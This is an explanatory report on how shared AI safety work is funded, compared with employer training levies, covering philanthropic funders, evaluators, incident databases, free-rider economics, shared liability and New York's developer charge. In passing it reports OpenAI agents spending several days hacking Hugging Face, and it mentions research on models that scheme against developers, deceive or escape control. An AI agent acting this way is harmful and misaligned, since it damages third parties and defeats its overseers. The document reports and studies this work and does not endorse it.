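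The Guarantee ended for political reasons before researchers could settle whether it increased training. Employers' organisations objected to the compulsion, and Gagnon and Smith cite employers' complaints about record-keeping. Stories of firms claiming conferences at holiday resorts as training also hurt the scheme's reputation, however rare such cases were. The Labor government that had created the Guarantee suspended it in July 1994, and a new conservative government abolished it in 1996.

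The abolition of Australia's scheme is weak evidence that it failed to increase training. Employers also lobbied to end Quebec's law, and governments there responded by exempting the smaller firms that found it most burdensome. The Australian government had fewer defenders to rely on. Most affected employers saw a cost, and a worker who got a better course thanks to the rule would have had no way of knowing the rule was the reason.

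### Deadweight and relabelling

Deadweight is hard to measure because it depends on what firms would have done without the levy, but Quebec's 2015 exemption allows a rough estimate. While the law still covered them, 85 per cent of the firms that later became exempt offered structured training. If the law was responsible for 14 to 17 percentage points of this, about four in five of the firms that trained would have offered some training without it. The proportion is probably higher among the larger firms that Quebec still covers, nearly all of which train. Some of these firms may train more because of the law, which the estimate does not capture.

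A train-or-pay scheme with this much deadweight wastes little public money, because firms are mostly spending their own. It does waste the time that thousands of firms spend documenting training they had already planned. In a levy-grant scheme, deadweight uses up money that the fund could have offered to undecided firms.

A levy can make training less attractive, because a firm's levy bill rises if training raises wages. *Training Funds and the Incidence of Training* (2015) examined administrative records from Mauritius, which has a levy-grant scheme. Larger, high-wage firms, which are the most likely to train without help, paid more into the fund than they received in subsidies. The smallest firms fared better. If large firms can already afford to train, such a fund may reduce their training, and total training then rises only if small firms add more than large ones cut. Such a scheme might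 be worth having to help small firms, but it would not obviously raise the total.

Relabelling existing training is even harder to count, because firms that do it have a strong incentive to describe the training as new. The clearest example is English graduate schemes that became apprenticeships. But the change may also give a scheme a set curriculum, an outside assessment and a qualification that other employers recognise. These benefit the trainee and make it easier for competitors to hire them, which is part of the point of supporting general skills. How much of the relabelling is waste depends on how much the training changed, which a fund's accounts do not record.

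France's 1971 rule inspired Quebec's. Gagnon and Smith review comparisons between France and Britain, which suggest that fewer French employees receive training, but that their courses last longer, cover a wider range of skills and bring somewhat higher returns. These differences are modest, and it is unclear whether they are real, because the studies used surveys that defined training and chose their samples differently.

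Such problems are common. Dostie cites a 2007 review of workplace training in Europe by Bassanini and colleagues, which criticized the lack of rigorous evaluations. Many of the studies it covered gave only descriptive figures and didn't estimate what would have happened otherwise. One reason is that training laws are usually national and rarely change, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Governments could help by introducing a levy region by region or changing the threshold in stages, but they have little incentive to run a test that might embarrass them.

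Better studies of other training incentives give some reason for caution. Abramovsky and colleagues (2011) found no evidence that pilot schemes in England that subsidised employers to train low-skilled staff increased training. In the Netherlands, employers could claim an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or over. Leuven and Oosterbeek (2004) found that the deduction led people to postpone training until they qualified and did not raise the overall amount. A simple comparison of workers just above and just below 40 would have made the policy look successful, because some training had been delayed until workers turned 40.

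## Who pays for shared AI safety work now?

No law makes AI developers pay for shared safety work the way levies make employers pay for training. New York's charge on large developers will cover the state's costs of overseeing them, but not research. Developers otherwise contribute what they choose, and most of the known funding for safety work done outside the companies comes from philanthropists.

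### Outside alignment research

The companies' main joint contribution is the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023 and helped start the fund that October. The fund has raised over $10 million from the four companies, three philanthropic organisations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum gives only the total, so the companies' share is unclear.

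The fund has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the more recent one, in which 11 recipients shared over $5 million, or roughly $460,000 each on average. The fund chose them from more than 100 proposals and announced them in December 2025, about a year after asking for applications. Their projects include tests of whether AI agents could carry out large-scale attacks and a monitor to detect models that scheme against their developers.

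The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, then took over managing the grants. It plans to spend the remaining money, probably less than $5 million, on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. It has not said that its members will add more.

The Alignment Project is larger and has more independent management. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, or about $36 million. Its partners include the British, Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several charities. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

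The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at an average of up to £450,000 each. Some grantees work on AI systems directly, while others use economics or mathematics to study how to control them. The institute also offers researchers computing power and advice from its staff.

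OpenAI had no say in choosing the projects. Its money paid for proposals that had already passed expert review, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. This suggests that the first round had more good proposals than it could fund, at least until the later partners joined. OpenAI's funding also shows that a developer will sometimes pay for research that it does not direct and that its rivals can use.

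The UK AI Security Institute said in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer of 2026, but that round has not taken place. *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The loss of key staff may be part of the reason, as members of the team that ran the project have helped to found Resolution, a new nonprofit that does alignment research. A voluntary fund can stop when a few people leave or its partners lose interest. Britain's construction levy also needs regular renewal, but its board has an income and permanent staff between renewals.

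Some developers offer outside researchers the use of their products instead of cash. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's Tinker service, which researchers use to train and adapt models. Credits cost the company less than their list price, and researchers cannot use them to pay salaries.

### The largest philanthropic funders

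Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

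The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, estimates what other organisations give. The table combines its figures with Coefficient's own.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |
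| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |

These figures add up to about $490 million in 2025 and $1.75 billion in 2026. The totals are rough because the bulletin's numbers are often best guesses, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives through another. The figure for Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, assumes it moved as much money in the second half of 2026 as in the first.

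In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, was finalising over $130 million in grants. This figure overstates the foundation's support for shared safety work, because the programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models. Zaremba did not say how much would go to model safety. The money comes from the value of the foundation's shares in OpenAI rather than the company's operating budget, so it is neither an ordinary charitable gift nor a direct payment by the developer.

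Coefficient accounts for about 70 per cent of the 2025 total, which gives its staff great influence over which ideas researchers pursue. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so Coefficient can act quickly. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. But if its staff think a researcher's approach is mistaken, the researcher has few other places to ask for that much money.

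Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant went to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient is its only funder so far. The grant is more than four times the size of the entire Alignment Project, and the process took six weeks.

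Future funding for AI safety may depend heavily on the developers' success. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this ties independent scrutiny of AI companies to their valuations. The $40 billion is a projection for all causes, and AI safety would receive only part of it. Coefficient also made its large August grants before either company had listed. But if Berger is right, a fall in AI share prices could cut the budgets of the people checking whether AI is safe.

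### Evaluations

Taxpayers pay for the government institutes that test AI models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the science department, began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money and has since recruited more than 100 technical staff. It also funds outside researchers. The institute's *Grants* describes awards of £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security, as well as 20 projects on wider risks to society. Developers mainly contribute early or privileged access to their models. The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department.

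Philanthropists pay for much of the independent testing. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI agents could act against their developers' wishes and escape their control, says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its donors include charitable foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also studies how easily people can misuse models, secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters.

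Evaluators go without developers' money partly by choice. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser rule in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, under which METR accepted gifts from some of those employees, within limits such as keeping them below half of its funding. METR still uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. This threatens its independence less than a salary would, but a developer could withdraw the access.

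A dispute over a mathematics test shows why evaluators are careful about funding. OpenAI paid Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, to build FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for testing models, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The arrangement made the score harder to trust, though it did not prove that OpenAI had trained its model on the test. Epoch now relies more on philanthropic money, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient in October 2026.

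In November 2026 OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, has published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests and will accept no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

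Under these terms, Transluce receives no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI has other kinds of control. It approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for further access and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI has not released. In return, Transluce keeps editorial control, can say publicly when a restriction affected its conclusions, and will give an unredacted version of the report to the OpenAI Foundation board committee that oversees safety.

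Critics think the programme falls short of the promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that outside researchers would get the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the work of Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

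Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their developers, has placed six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It also won a recent grant from the AI Safety Fund, which combines money from rival developers and charities. Some developers' money may therefore reach Apollo through the fund, which would make Apollo less dependent on any single company's goodwill. One proposal would go further and have developers pay all their assessors through a shared pool.

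### Incident databases

The main public databases of AI incidents depend on modest nonprofit or public money. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database with help from donors and volunteer editors. The AIAAIC Repository, which began in 2019, is also independent and relies on volunteers. The OECD, funded by its member governments, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which searches news reports automatically. There appears to be no public figure for the combined cost of the three.

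These databases mostly record what journalists or members of the public have noticed. Journalists can report that a chatbot gave somebody dangerous advice, but a failure during a developer's internal testing usually becomes public only if the company discloses it. Volunteers therefore often cannot collect the records that would be most useful to other developers.

Developers share some of this information privately. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The Forum's *Publications* page lists a progress update from February 2026 and a paper on incident reporting and response from May 2026. The member companies pay for the Forum, so this is the clearest case of developers jointly funding safety records. The cost is probably small, since the companies already have the information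 and mainly need a secure way to exchange it.

The public and most researchers cannot see what the companies exchange. Developers outside the Forum cannot learn from its warnings either, although their models may have the same weaknesses.

A detailed investigation costs much more than a database entry, and philanthropists pay for a lot of this work too. In 2026, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit that relies heavily on funding from Coefficient. OpenAI supplied the access, but charitable money had built the expertise it needed. Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended over $70 million more for Redwood over two years.

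### Training safety researchers

The nearest equivalent of a poached apprentice is a researcher who trains on a charity-funded fellowship and then joins an AI developer. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, is based in Berkeley. It pays new researchers a stipend and pairs them with experienced mentors for about three months. Its graduates have gone to Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as to nonprofits and government institutes, and some have started organisations such as Apollo Research.

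AI developers give MATS very little. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations of about $20.9 million in 2025, with no AI developer among the listed donors. About 96 per cent of the cash came from Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Anthropic provided $35,000 in credits in 2024, Google provided free use of its models worth about $100,000 in 2025, and OpenAI gave access to its products worth $120,000 in 2026. Together these equal about 1 per cent of the cash MATS received in 2025 alone. Thinking Machines Lab also gave research grants of unstated value.

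Some MATS mentors work for developers, so companies also contribute their employees' time. That time could be worth much more than the credits. When BIBB added up what apprentices cost German firms, trainers' time made up a quarter of the gross cost. But mentors also get research help and an early look at possible recruits. MATS doesn't assign a monetary value to mentors' time, so nobody can say whether the developers' contribution comes close to what they gain.

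Anthropic also runs its own fellowship. It pays the fellows, covers their computing costs and later hires some of them, much as a German firm does with its apprentices. Anthropic bears the cost when a fellow leaves for a rival, but it can choose the people and topics that suit it best. A MATS fellow usually has a wider choice of mentors and future employers.

MATS's accounts do not show how many graduates joined each developer or how long they stayed, so it is impossible to work out how much free training the developers receive. Moskovitz and Tuna are nonetheless paying part of the cost of recruiting and training staff for some of the richest start-ups in the world. The charity's money is not necessarily wasted, because a graduate who does alignment research at Anthropic may do more for safety there than at a nonprofit with less access to advanced models.

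Philanthropists also compete with these companies for people the philanthropists helped to train. Barnes wrote that METR's ability to recruit depended partly on its fundraising, because AI companies were offering such high pay. Resolution pays well above nonprofit and academic salaries but does not try to match the equity developers offer. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to raise salaries, so some of the growth in safety funding goes to higher pay for people already in the field.

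Staff also move in the other direction. Coefficient is looking for founders of new safety projects and thinks many employees of frontier developers could achieve more by starting one. Resolution recruited much of its founding team from the British government, and an American charity is now paying them to continue work that British taxpayers funded at the institute. They intend to keep doing alignment research and publish some of it, so other countries and companies may benefit as much as before, but the institute has to replace them.

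### How the sums compare with revenue

The AI Safety Fund has raised an average of a little over $3 million a year since it began. A company just above New York's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers could have paid for the whole fund with less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue. Google and Microsoft each have annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars.

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million, or about 0.06 per cent of its 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion according to press reports. Philanthropic funders gave far more that year, $490 million, but that equals only about 4 per cent of OpenAI's revenue.

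These comparisons exclude developers' internal safety spending, which is probably much more than they give to outside researchers. OpenAI says it invests heavily in alignment research but gives no amount. In 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of future AI systems. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and former staff said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

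Even if every developer published its safety spending, the figures might be hard to compare. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so one company could count this work as safety research while another counted it as product development. Firms covered by Quebec's law face a similar choice about what to call training, but they have to keep records that an auditor can check. Developers have no equivalent rule for safety spending. They also generally don't say how much of the research they pay for is available to competitors, which is the part that matters for a shared fund.

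## Is AI safety work underfunded for the same reason as training?

If a safety result costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers, none of them will produce it alone. A fund that charges each developer 2 can pay for the result, leaving each of them 2 better off.

Each would do better still if the others paid. If four developers pay 2.5 each, they each gain 1.5, while the fifth gets the result free and gains 4. If another drops out, the remaining three pay 3.33 each and still gain slightly. Two developers would lose money, because each would pay 5 for something worth 4. Three developers might therefore fund the result voluntarily, but each would rather be one of the two who pay nothing, so they may all wait for one another unless the charge is compulsory.

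So far this is the same free-rider problem that poaching causes, but the spending needed grows differently with the number of firms. An industry with twice as many firms needs about twice as many trained workers, while a published result costs 10 whether five or ten developers use it. With ten developers, each is charged 1 instead of 2.

Who does the work also matters less in research than in training. Training grants to firms pay for more training than the same money given to colleges, because the firms cover most of the cost. But a developer that gains 4 from a result costing 10 needs a grant of more than 6, so the fund pays most of the cost anyway. It could just as well pay a university or a nonprofit, unless the work needs access to unreleased models.

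### Safety that customers pay for

Some safety work does not need a shared fund. A chatbot that presents invented claims as fact annoys customers and keeps banks from relying on it, so a company that solved this problem would win business from its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses this example to argue that competition makes developers invest heavily in preventing frequent, visible failures. This spending resembles a firm's investment in skills that only it can use.

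The same article argues that developers neglect rare catastrophes because preventing something that customers have never seen brings in little revenue. As suggestive evidence, it cites press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or running them only after release, and a survey in which 70 per cent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give safety research more priority. When the survey's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, fewer people chose "much more" priority. These answers are opinions about priorities and do not measure what companies spend. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by a large group of experts, noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. It added that reputational risk might encourage more investment than short-term competition would suggest.

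Developers may spend too little even on safety that customers want. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / n^β

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *n* is the effective amount of data used for safety training, and *b* and β set how much accidents cost and how quickly more data reduces that cost. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents.

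The provider's safety training lowers costs for all its customers, while a customer's own training helps only that customer. The provider negotiates an access fee with each customer, so it collects only part of the benefit and may invest too little. But customers generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, because each wants an advantage over the others.

This is close to Stevens's account of training, in which someone else gets part of the return. But here that part goes to paying customers, so a levy on rival developers would not obviously help. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard raises investment, although a strict one could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. The model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophes.

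### Harm to outsiders

Many people whom AI systems could harm are neither developers nor customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of people whose faces appear in fake intimate images. The company whose model made the images bears little of the harm, so it has a weaker incentive to prevent it. That incentive is weaker still when the harm is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace.

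A levy that developers set in their own interest would therefore be too small. Suppose another result costs 25 and is worth 4 to each of the five developers and 30 to everybody else. Its total value is 50, twice its cost, but the developers would have to pay 5 each to gain 4. In a vote like the one before each British construction levy, they would reject a levy to fund it.

Training also benefits people outside the firms that pay for it, especially the trainees. But employers' interests are closer to the public's in training than in AI safety, since most of the value of a bricklayer's skill goes to the bricklayer, the employer and the customer. The argument for charging AI developers therefore has to rest partly on their responsibility for the risk. Pollution charges follow the same reasoning, which can justify charging developers more than they gain from the safety work.

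### Why a small group might still cooperate

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that people with a common interest will usually fail to pay for it unless their group is small or somebody compels them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that critics came to call this the "zero contribution thesis". Olson made an exception for small groups because each member receives a large share of the benefit. A member will pay for the whole thing if

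member's share of the group's benefit > cost ÷ group's total benefit

In the five-developer example, each developer receives one fifth of the total benefit, but the work costs half of the total benefit, so nobody pays. A developer that received more than half of the benefit would pay for everything, and the others would benefit without paying. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. He also expected small groups to provide too little, since each member stops paying once its own gain from spending more would be less than the cost.

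Frontier developers are few enough to fit Olson's exception. In late 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They have cooperated to some extent, but their joint fund is small, which is roughly what Olson would have predicted. xAI and all Chinese developers were outside the Forum, and they can use whatever its members publish.

When a good costs the same however many people use it, larger groups are more likely to contain somebody willing to pay for everyone, as Oliver and Marwell (1988) point out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. If each developer has a one-in-ten chance of valuing a particular result enough to fund it alone, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent with five developers and 88 per cent with twenty. Larger groups lose this advantage if the cost is more than any member could or would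 pay, as it may be for the largest research programmes. Having few developers makes it easier for them to strike a bargain and notice who breaks it, but harder to find one willing to fund the work alone.

Rivalry also makes the bargain harder. Olson observed that firms in a market want competitors to leave, while a lobbying group welcomes new members because they share the cost. AI developers are in both positions, since they would like others to help pay for alignment research but also want to release the next model first.

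*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this could become a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, and the others follow to keep their places. In the extreme case, they cut so much that winning is barely worth it. Regulators and customers can stop the decline before that point by refusing unsafe products. A levy that takes the same amount from every company would not change their places in the race, so they may accept it more readily than a voluntary contribution. But a developer that has paid the levy can still release a model before its own staff have finished testing it.

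### What developers will not share

Developers may have good commercial reasons to keep their research secret. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, trains a model to give answers that people prefer, which makes the model both safer and more useful. A company that publishes a better version also helps its rivals improve their products.

Suppose a result costs 10 and is worth 12 to the developer that produces it, but only 9 if its rivals also have it. The developer pays for the research, keeps the result secret and gains 2, while four other developers go without something worth 4 to each of them. A fund could get the result published by offering the developer more than 3, which is much less than the research costs. Training levies have no equivalent to this payment, and a fund that paid only for new research would miss such opportunities.

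Fear of competition law also discourages sharing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways developers could cooperate, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to each other, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A joint pause is the hardest to defend because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. The other activities look legally safer, though Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would probably win. A levy set by law would avoid some of this difficulty because developers would not have to agree on anything among themselves.

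Safety research is also much harder to count than apprentices. Bremen's fund can pay a fixed grant for each apprentice, but alignment research has no comparable unit. A hundred papers may achieve less than a single one, and a method that controls today's models may fail on stronger ones. A fund would have to choose projects on their merits, which leaves room for favouritism and error. Checking what developers do with grants would be difficult too. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that many developers reveal too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims. Relabelling existing work to qualify for funding, already a problem in training schemes, would be easier here.

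### Firms that could not pay for a catastrophe

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, attributes the underinvestment more to the limit on what a firm can lose than to the difficulty of profiting from alignment tools, which are non-rival and easy to copy. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and no AI company could pay for damage on that scale. Lawyers call a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. It has no financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it owns, and the victims bear the rest. Competition between developers then pushes safety spending lower, and regulators move too slowly to correct it.

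His remedy is to make the other frontier developers cover losses that the responsible developer cannot pay. He models it on the American state associations in which insurers cover the claims of a member that has failed. A formula could estimate each developer's risk from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue, and safer firms would owe less. The other developers would normally pay only after the responsible firm had run out of money, so that no firm could pass on losses it was able to bear.

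For example, suppose five developers have 100 each, and one of them could cause a catastrophe costing 1,000. A precaution costing 3 would lower the chance of this by one percentage point, saving society 10 on average. But the developer can lose only 100, so it would not take a precaution that saves it only 1. Under shared liability, the other four could also lose their 100, so the precaution would save each of them 1 as well. The group would save 5 by spending 3, so the four would have a reason to press the fifth to take the precaution or to help pay for it.

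The example also shows two weaknesses. First, the industry has only 500, so it would still refuse a precaution that costs 6 and saves society 10. Second, the careless developer needs another 2 before the precaution is worthwhile, but each of its rivals gains only 1 from it. None of them will pay the 2 alone, so the firms that are supposed to watch each other face the free-rider problem again. Five developers could probably overcome it. It helps that one firm's recklessness threatens all the others, which gives them more reason to watch.

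Shared liability could also make the original safety result worth paying for. Suppose each developer still saves 4 by using the result, and saves another 2 for each rival that uses it, because it is less likely to have to pay for a catastrophe that rival causes. If all five use the result, each gains 12, which is more than the cost of 10, so any one of them would fund the work and give the result away. Friedman expects firms to respond to shared liability by developing and sharing alignment tools, and expects some to form mutual insurers, as large American law firms have done.

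A levy collects money every year and spends it on work that somebody has chosen. Shared liability collects nothing until a disaster happens and leaves firms to decide how to prevent one. It therefore avoids the problem of measuring research, but, as Friedman accepts of his own scheme, it works only if firms believe a court would hold them responsible. *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), a model bill for American states, would make liability claims easier by treating frontier models as products. It would also allow joint liability along the chain of companies behind a product, whereas Friedman's scheme spreads liability among competitors.

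The American nuclear power industry has used a version of this idea for decades. If an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, the operators of all the others must contribute, up to a fixed limit. An AI catastrophe might destroy the value of the other developers just when they had to pay, since investors would probably flee the whole industry. If the disaster were bad enough to stop the courts from working, nobody could collect the money.

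Both diagnoses can be right. Limited liability lowers the value each developer puts on a safety result, and free riding stops developers from paying even for results they do value. Shared liability mainly raises that value, which is 4 in the example, while a levy collects the contribution of 2 regardless of it. If Friedman is right about the main cause, though, developers would resist a levy of the proper size, because it would mostly buy protection for other people.

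### Would developers pass the German court's test?

The Federal Constitutional Court allows a special levy only if the payers form a homogeneous group, they have a particular responsibility for the task, and the money is spent in the group's interest.

Developers should easily meet the first requirement, that the group be homogeneous. BIBB points out that the court treated public and private employers, sole traders and corporations as one homogeneous group. The handful of companies that train very large models have far more in common than those employers do.

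The court's *Urteil vom 10. Dezember 1980* requires payers to be responsible for the task, meaning evidently closer to it than any other group or taxpayers in general. Developers control how their models are trained and who can access them, so they are clearly closest to evaluations and incident records. The case for holding them responsible is weaker for training researchers, which universities normally do and which also benefits governments.

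Group benefit is the main difficulty. If preventing a catastrophe mostly benefits outsiders, a court might conclude that protecting them is a general task of the state and should be funded by taxes. Bavaria made a similar objection in 1977, arguing that the training levy mainly helped young people looking for training places while employers bore the cost. The court rejected this argument, so a levy can benefit others as long as it also benefits those who pay it. AI developers could benefit from a levy that helps prevent an accident damaging to the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, not just those of the company responsible.

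The closest legal precedent is Ziehm's 2017 opinion, *Modelle zur Finanzierung vorsorgeorientierter Risikoforschung im Bereich der Gen- und Biotechnologie*, which considered a levy on biotech companies to fund independent research into the risks of their products. Regulators need such research to question the companies' own studies. Ziehm found the companies homogeneous and responsible enough for a levy, but said only that group benefit was by no means ruled out. Her caution is notable because Testbiotech, a group critical of genetic engineering, commissioned the opinion. She also suggested an earmarked tax, which would not require proof of a group benefit.

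Later rulings do not settle the question. According to notes on public finance law from the Universität Bonn, the benefit must be evident when the payers' responsibility arises almost entirely from state support for their group, and levies for joint advertising failed on this ground. A safety levy would rest on the risks developers create, so it might face a less demanding standard. The court still wants such levies to be rare exceptions. A fund limited to evaluations and incident records would be easier to defend than one that paid for any AI-related research.

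### How close is the match for each kind of safety work?

Training safety researchers is the closest match, because developers hire people whom others have trained, but that does not automatically justify a levy. Pay for leading AI staff can be very high. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired Ruoming Pang from Apple with a package worth more than $200 million. If salaries rise to match what researchers are worth, Becker's argument applies, and people heading for well-paid jobs could accept low pay while they learn. Those who want to work for governments or nonprofits could not expect to recover the cost of accepting low pay. German firms also hardly changed their training when they lost apprentices to rivals. A levy might therefore do more to shift the cost of training from charities to developers than to increase the number of researchers.

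Alignment research has a free-rider problem, as training does, but poaching isn't the cause. Its results can benefit everyone at no extra cost, there are no trainees who could pay for it, and many of the people it protects are outside the industry. These are stronger reasons for compulsory funding than those behind most training levies. But paying firms a fixed grant for each unit of work, as some training levies do, would not work for alignment research because nobody can define a unit of it.

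A new method for evaluating AI models is much like other research, and many developers can use it. Testing a particular model mostly concerns its developer and the people the model might harm, so rivals have little reason to pay for it. The better comparison for this testing is the German chamber, which examines apprentices and charges firms for its services. The reason to pool the money would be to keep the examiner independent of the company it examines.

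Incident databases cost little, and one developer's use of them doesn't limit another's, so lack of money is the smallest part of their problem. A developer that reports a failure may help its competitors, invite lawsuits and embarrass itself. A levy could pay for staff to maintain the records and investigate serious cases, but it would not make companies disclose what they know. Getting that information requires a legal duty to report, and other developers need some way to learn from the reports.

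## What charges on AI developers exist or have been proposed?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a legal duty to report serious AI failures and, from 1 January 2027, charges the largest developers for the cost of running the system. Illinois will require developers to have independent audits from 2028. Researchers, advocates and politicians have proposed a shared fund for testing models, a tax credit and taxes on AI, among other measures, though some of these have little to do with safety.

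### New York's assessment

The charge was a late addition to the Act. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill that legislators had passed in June 2025, or to replace its text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, agreed on a version close to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The compromise removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fines by 90%. It also added the charge, which developers will pay to fund the state's administration of the Act. Neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law included such a charge.

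Hochul signed the amendments in March 2026. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires the Department of Financial Services to divide the cost of administering the Act among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". The department already recovers its costs from the banks and insurers it supervises.

Only large frontier developers have to pay. Revenue from any source counts toward the $500 million threshold, so a company with a large advertising business qualifies as soon as it starts training a big enough model. A start-up with little revenue pays nothing, even if its model is larger, but it must still report incidents. Companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them are not frontier developers, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*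 (2026) explains. Unlike the original bill, the final Act also leaves out "distilled" models, which developers train to imitate a larger model.

The money may cover the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. An office within the department will register developers, receive their incident reports and read their regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It will also write regulations and produce the annual report on incidents. The Act does not require the office to test models or pay for research, and a grant for alignment research would be hard to justify as an administrative cost. But the office can add reporting requirements, which would increase the costs it can recover from developers.

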